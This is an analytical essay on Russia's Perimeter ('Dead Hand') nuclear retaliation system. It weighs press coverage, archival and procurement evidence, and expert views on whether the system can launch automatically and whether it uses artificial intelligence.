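Most reports explained the system in a single clause, in varying terms. National Security Journal quoted The New York Times as calling it a system for "a last-ditch, automatic nuclear strike". Other outlets called it "automated" or "semi-automatic". Two later articles for general readers gave more detail. The British entertainment site LADbible published *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets* in March 2026, and Noude (2026) wrote *Nucléaire* for the Beninese news site La Nouvelle Tribune.

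| Outlet and date | How it described the system | Human operators mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| TASS, 31 July 2025 | Built to ensure a "guaranteed retaliatory strike" | No |
| Meduza, 31 July 2025 | Designed to "automatically launch" a strike | No |
| Reuters, in StratNews Global, 31 July 2025 | "semi-automated" | No |
| Smith and colleagues for AFP, 1 August 2025 | "automated" | No |
| NDTV, 1 August 2025 | "automatic or semi-automatic" | No |
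| AFP, 2 August 2025 | "semi-automatic" | No |
| RFE/RL, August 2025 | Designed to "automatically launch" missiles | No |
| NV, 5 August 2025 | Designed to launch weapons "automatically" | No |
| LADbible, March 2026 | "fully automated" Dead Hand, "semi-automated" Perimeter | Yes |
| Noude, August 2026 | Needs no direct human approval | Yes |

AFP changed its wording overnight from "automated" to "semi-automatic", though the system had not changed. Reuters came closest to the evidence, because "semi-automated" indicates that people are involved, though not where. None of the eight 2025 reports in the table mentions the officers in the bunker. TASS said nothing about automation and used the word "guaranteed", as Kiselyov had on state television in 2014.

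Fedorov placed the Dead Hand's headquarters at Mount Yamantau. The command post that Podvig and the purchasing records describe is in a different mountain, Kosvinsky Kamen.

LADbible did mention the people in the bunkers and listed the conditions they check before a launch. But it also said Medvedev had spoken of something Russia "has not publicly mentioned since 1985". This is wrong, since Karakayev discussed the system on the record with a national newspaper in 2011, when he was a serving commander, and Kiselyov had also boasted about it on television. Perimeter entered service in secret in 1985, and the writer seems to have mistaken that year for the last time Russia talked about it.

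Other outlets cited the 2011 confirmation to give Medvedev's post more weight, but they garbled it. Latin Times, citing Time, wrote that nobody had ever officially confirmed the system, but that a retired commander of the missile forces had acknowledged it in 2011 and said it could be reactivated. Karakayev was the serving commander in 2011, and he said the system was already on combat duty. The word "retired" would fit Viktor Yesin, who spoke about the system in 2018, so someone may have confused the two generals.

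### The remark a year later

The story resurfaced on 6 August 2026, when the Russian site ABN24 published a summary (Бреслер, 2026) of an article by the American journalist Michael Natale in *Popular Mechanics*. According to the summary, Natale writes that Medvedev's words probably sent a shiver through anyone who had worked in foreign policy or national security over the past forty years. ABN24 turned this into a headline about the United States trembling at Medvedev's words. Medvedev had made the joke for his Russian followers, and ABN24 presented the American writer's alarm to Russian readers as proof that it had worked.

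The technical description in Бреслер follows Yarynich's 2009 account fairly closely. The summary calls the system "semi-automatic", but the description includes no human role after someone switches the system on. The summary also cites Natale as writing that the system is dormant and that Russian officials have "tacitly" acknowledged it for years. "Dormant" is a defensible description of the system in peacetime, but "tacitly" is wrong because Karakayev had openly acknowledged it.

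Three days later Noude reported that the system had resurfaced "in recent days" because of Medvedev's allusion, which was by then a year old. The most likely explanation is that the renewed coverage made the remark look new. The article also traces the system to fear of Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, but Reagan announced that programme in 1983, and Perimeter had been in development since 1974. It describes several interruptions in service followed by a confirmed return to combat duty in 2011. Karakayev had not mentioned a return, and Podvig objects to all talk of reactivation, arguing that the system was never switched off.

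In the article, Noude cites Hoffman to correct what he calls a widespread idea, explaining that officers make the final decision to launch. This contradicts the headline, which describes an apocalypse programmed "without human intervention".

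## Is Perimeter automatic, and is it artificial intelligence?

Whether Perimeter can order a launch without a person is a separate question from whether it contains artificial intelligence. A Soviet document and a retired general who worked on the system provide decent evidence on the first question, but there is very little evidence on the second.

### The Belyakov memorandum

In 1985, the year Perimeter entered service, Oleg Belyakov, head of the defence industry department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation wasn't getting enough attention. According to Khodorkovsky's *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (2026), the proposal was for Soviet leaders to put the system into automatic mode if a nuclear war looked close, and to formally tell the adversary that they had done so.

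Belyakov complained in the memorandum that his proposal for automatic operation had been neglected, which is good evidence that Perimeter did not run automatically at the time. The evidence is stronger because he was writing inside the party and had no obvious reason to bluff, unlike Karakayev, who was talking to a newspaper in 2011 and had an enemy to deter. Belyakov may not have known every detail of how the General Staff meant to run the system, but he would probably have heard if it had adopted his proposal.

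The memorandum is also consistent with Viktor Surikov's account, in which a party secretary backed an automatic trigger and the chief of the General Staff rejected it. Belyakov may have supported the trigger and kept arguing for it after it was rejected.

Podvig points out that even Belyakov's scheme would have switched the machine on only in a "threatening period", the Soviet term for the run-up to a war. He presumes that the leaders would have done this by issuing the preliminary command at the start of the crisis, instead of waiting for the early-warning system to detect missiles.

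The document can't settle what happened after 1985, and for that the best new evidence came out in 2026.

### What the builders bought for Object 1335

On 26 September 2026 Danwatch, The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center published a joint investigation of the command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen. The Dossier Center is a Russian investigative group founded by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a former oil magnate who opposes Putin from exile. Danwatch had spent many months of 2024 copying documents from a public Russian purchasing database. The authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access, and the reporters got around these attempts with computer scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The partners also used satellite images and photographs that Russian soldiers had posted online, according to The Insider.

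According to the records, the military ordered about 20,000 tonnes of steel for the site between 2018 and 2024, along with drilling equipment, mine ventilation, earthquake-resistant air conditioning, and filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination. In 2020 alone, the contractors used 5,429 light fittings, 30 transformers and 160 ventilation units. The main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart. Per Goltermann, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, estimated that the concrete would have been enough for at least 150,000 square metres of surface.

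This is strong evidence that Russia has enlarged a bunker meant to keep people and equipment working through a nuclear attack. It does not indicate whether a person or an automatic system gives the launch order, because an automatic command post and a manned one both need lights and filtered air. If anything, the filtered air suggests that people would be inside. The Times acknowledged that it could not confirm the exact purpose of some parts of the site, according to the Russian business news outlet BFM.ru (2026).

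Danwatch said in its headline that Russia had "reactivated" a doomsday system, and reported that military analysts had for decades believed Object 1335 to be dormant. "Nothing was ever deactivated," Podvig told The Insider. His best evidence is from the investigation itself, a poster found by the Dossier Center with a history of military unit 20003, which operates the site. The poster dates the start of construction to 1982 and describes the work as continuing to the present day. Podvig thinks this chronology leaves no doubt that the command post has been working for some time and never closed.

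The Russian agency Interfax had already run a headline in November 2018 that Perimeter "has been modernized", after the interview with Viktor Yesin, according to Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*

"Upgraded" would have been the right word for the headline. The upgrade does seem to have included something new, since a Russian colonel wrote that the site went on combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation.

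According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), the Sunday Times quoted Podvig calling Perimeter essentially a communications system. The idea of a revival spread much more widely than the quotation. On 2 October, under a headline calling Putin paranoid, the Danish tabloid B.T. reported that Russia had revived a secret Cold War system (Christensen, 2026, *Afsløring af dommedagsplan*). Podvig had rejected that interpretation two days earlier, arguing that any nuclear power needs a command system that can survive an attack.

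Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence in Norway, connected the protection of the site with American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran, as quoted in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* (2026), the Russian government's newspaper. Fear of such bombs may well have shaped the design, but the strikes themselves can't have, because purchases for the work peaked in 2020 and 2021, years earlier.

### Khalin's two modes

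The claim that Perimeter can work automatically comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop the system and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He writes about it fairly openly in *Veteran Missileman*, a military newspaper. According to Khalin, the system can work "both in automated and in automatic mode" after the upgrade (Podvig's translation). In 2026 he wrote again that the site had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike" (quoted by The Insider).

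Khalin uses both *avtomatizirovanny* ("automated") and *avtomatichesky* ("automatic"). A Russian engineer who puts the two adjectives side by side is deliberately distinguishing between two modes.

He is a good witness to what the equipment can do because he worked on it and puts his name to the claim. He also made the claim in a newspaper for old rocket officers, an unlikely place to try to frighten Washington. But he is praising his own project, so he may be overstating its abilities. He describes a capability and doesn't claim that anyone has ever switched on the automatic mode, or that Russia's plans call for it.

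Khodorkovsky takes Khalin's claim to mean that a safeguard has been removed. In the older arrangement, a person in a protected command post made the final decision and could hesitate, question the information and check it again. He argues that the sequence can now go ahead without that person, though the leadership would first have to put the system into automatic mode.

Podvig writes that the automatic option already existed in the 1980s. In principle the procedure always allowed it, because once the leaders have issued the preliminary command, the only remaining step is to confirm that an attack has happened. He also doubts that the automatic and human-operated modes differ much at a reserve command post. He asks whether, if the rule is to launch when certain conditions hold, it matters if an operator sees a red light and turns a key or the signal goes straight to the key's circuit.

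Whether an officer or a circuit makes the final decision matters more in some cases than others. If the leaders issue the preliminary command only after the warning system reports missiles, the bunker has authority to act for a short time, and explosions during that time almost certainly mean war, so an officer would add little. But suppose the leaders switch to automatic mode at the start of a crisis, as in Belyakov's scheme, and the crisis lasts two weeks. On the ninth day, a warhead explodes by accident at a Russian base and a fault cuts the line to the General Staff. These events might meet a circuit's conditions for acting, but an officer would see one explosion where an American first strike should have produced hundreds, and might well wait. How much an officer would help in this case depends on what the circuit requires before it acts, which no outsider knows. So Podvig's point holds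 for the normal procedure, but Khodorkovsky is right to worry about a long crisis.

Podvig is more concerned about automation at the start of the process, when someone has to assess the early-warning data and decide whether to issue the preliminary command. Machines already do part of that work in Russia and the United States. Satellites and radars can be wrong in ways that a nuclear explosion on home soil can't, and people have only minutes to judge their reports. Podvig cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who treated a 1983 satellite alarm as false, as an example of an operator acting reasonably, though he thinks the story is more complicated than the usual account. He adds that having people in the chain may not matter if they act automatically themselves.

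This evidence makes it hard to maintain that Perimeter could never act without a person. Podvig came close to that position in 2006, when he wrote that the system "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". The Insider quoted that line two days before his 2026 post conceded that there was an automatic option in the 1980s. The two statements are largely compatible, because in 2006 he was writing only about the command missiles, which launch only when they receive an order, while the 2026 post covered the whole arrangement around them. The 2006 quotation is still misleading on its own.

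The newer position also has a gap. Podvig names no document showing that working automatic equipment existed in the 1980s, and Surikov, who said he designed some, also said nobody built it. Automatic operation may have been only "possible in principle". Korobushin said in 1992 that the system had an automatic trigger, which was off in peacetime and meant for a crisis. Khalin's articles make this account somewhat more plausible, but they describe equipment after a modern upgrade, so they don't confirm it for the Soviet version. The position on actual use hasn't changed. Khodorkovsky reports Podvig's view that no document shows the Soviet system ever running in fully automatic mode, and Khalin's articles don't show the Russian one doing so.

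### The Russian press that autumn

Russian outlets close to the state mostly welcomed the Western alarm, and they gave incompatible accounts of the machine that had caused it.

The state broadcaster Vesti gave two different descriptions of Perimeter on 28 September. In the afternoon, Vesti (2026) described it as a command and communications complex for passing on a retaliatory order, and quoted the political philosopher Alexander Kazakov, who agreed with Podvig that it had never been off. That evening, Vesti quoted the military analyst Mikhail Khodarenok as saying that Perimeter itself will set Russia's nuclear forces in motion when contact with the leadership is lost.

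Lenta.ru, relaying the nationalist outlet Tsargrad, said that a burst of gamma radiation starts a 20-minute wait, and that a command missile then sends the launch signal if no order has arrived. It also quoted Stanislav Krapivnik, a former American army officer, who presented the quality Khodorkovsky fears as an advantage, arguing that a system with thousands of sensors, unlike people, cannot be bribed or frightened.

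*Rossiyskaya Gazeta* made the strongest claim. Its article of 27 September said that an autonomous control system, "a complex software package based on artificial intelligence", decides whether to launch the command missiles. According to the article, the software takes in data from warning radars and from seismic, radiation and pressure sensors, and can act without a command from the defence ministry. The article also described a timer mode, in which the leaders start a countdown and the system acts unless somebody stops it. This closely resembles the countdown plan the Soviets considered and rejected. The article names no source for its claim about artificial intelligence, but it quotes a developer called "Vladimir Yarynin", presumably a garbling of Valery Yarynich.

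Two weeks later *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026), the newspaper of the Russian parliament, retold Yarynich's account instead, in which launch authority passes to whoever is on duty deep in a protected bunker. That account leaves the decision to a person, whereas the government's newspaper had described software making it. The disagreement suggests that the two papers were not both following an official line, if there was one.

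No official seems to have said which is right. The magazine *Profile* (2026) did not list Perimeter among the main topics of Dmitry Peskov's briefing on 29 September. The closest thing to an official comment dates from 2018, when Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, confirmed that Perimeter still worked effectively and said that those responsible for it were taking "changing circumstances" into account. The news site Life.ru (2026), which receives money from Russia's digital development ministry, repeated the remark in October as proof that the system adapts to modern conditions, but Ryabkov's phrase is too vague to support any claim about software.

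### A list of conditions and a judgement

Yarynich and others described the procedure as a short, fixed list of yes-or-no checks on the switch, the sensors and the line to the General Staff. Engineers in the 1980s could build this with relays and simple computers. Like a smoke alarm, it acts automatically but is not intelligent.

What people now call artificial intelligence would work differently. Its designers would train it on examples, such as recordings of earthquakes, test explosions and radar tracks, and it would estimate how likely it was that an attack was under way, using a rule that nobody had written down. An officer can read a fixed list of conditions beforehand and work out what would happen if a meteor exploded over Moscow. The only way to find out what a trained model would do is to test it, and there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack on Russia to test it with.

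Being automatic therefore doesn't make a system artificial intelligence. Nor does using artificial intelligence make a system automatic, since a trained model might sort warning data for officers who still make every decision. Khalin's statement is about who takes the last step, and doesn't describe how the machine evaluates the evidence.

The software on the modernised equipment is not publicly known. No one has published a description of the control component Khalin worked on, and its software can't be inferred from orders for cable and transformers. It may contain a trained model, or the same list of conditions on newer computers. The second seems likelier to me, but only because a designer with a simple test that works has little reason to replace it with one he can't inspect.

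There is better reason to expect artificial intelligence in missile warning, at the other end of the chain. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, writes in an article for the Russian International Affairs Council that such technologies are "used or planned for use" to improve Russia's missile warning system and make its control of nuclear weapons more robust. He doesn't say whether they are already in use, and he doesn't name Perimeter. Still, Podvig thinks missile warning is the step where automation could do real harm.

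### Where the label came from

Neither of the two Russian statements that made Perimeter famous described it as artificial intelligence. Karakayev didn't mention AI in 2011, and the reports on Medvedev's joke in 2025 mostly called the system automatic or semi-automatic.

An early use of the artificial intelligence label falls between them and has no visible connection with either. On 15 September 2017 the blog Fanatical Futurist ran Griffin (2017), *Russia reportedly re-activates autonomous "Deadhand" AI, plugs it into nuclear arsenal*. The headline combined artificial intelligence with the "reactivation" that Podvig was still denying nine years later. In 2019 Ryabikhin passed on "unconfirmed information" that artificial intelligence software ran the central part of the system. *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*'s 2026 sentence is similar enough to his to suggest a common origin, but it omits the word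 "unconfirmed".

Also in 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own "dead hand", and proposed basing it on artificial intelligence. Because they used the Russian system's nickname for a possible American system, a later writer could easily assume that the Russian one used artificial intelligence too. That anyone did so is only a guess, and Griffin's headline shows that the label was already in use about two years earlier.

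In a headline of 1 October 2026, Life.ru promised to explain how the Dead Hand's "neural network" would send NATO back to the Stone Age. The article quotes Anatoly Matviychuk, a retired colonel, who describes an artificial intelligence that periodically requests a response and treats silence as a sign that people have lost control. This is the old check on the line to the General Staff, described in new vocabulary. Another source, Pyotr Kazulsky, a former employee of a computing institute, recalls a computer in the late 1990s that gave the order within 45 seconds of finishing its checks. Life.ru adds that the present system "reportedly" has a neural network and is faster, but it doesn't identify who reported this and offers no evidence that the system has a neural network.

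These few accounts are evidence that the label is popular, but none is based on a document or a named person who claims to have worked on such software for Perimeter.

Scholars who cite Perimeter as a precedent are usually more careful. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call it semi-autonomous. They describe a system that monitors for an attack and, if it can't reach the leadership, automatically hands launch authority to a lower-ranking official but doesn't launch automatically. They cite it to show that a state has already automated part of a nuclear launch decision, and they stress that the system's purpose was defensive.

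Schwartz and Horowitz themselves worry that a state might use automation to attack. They surveyed British members of parliament and the general public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries with nuclear attack if they come to its aid. When the threat was automated, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down. The scenario was invented, and a cabinet in a real crisis might respond differently from people answering a survey. But if the result applies even partly to real governments, they have a reason to let the world believe that a machine controls their nuclear weapons, whether or not one does.
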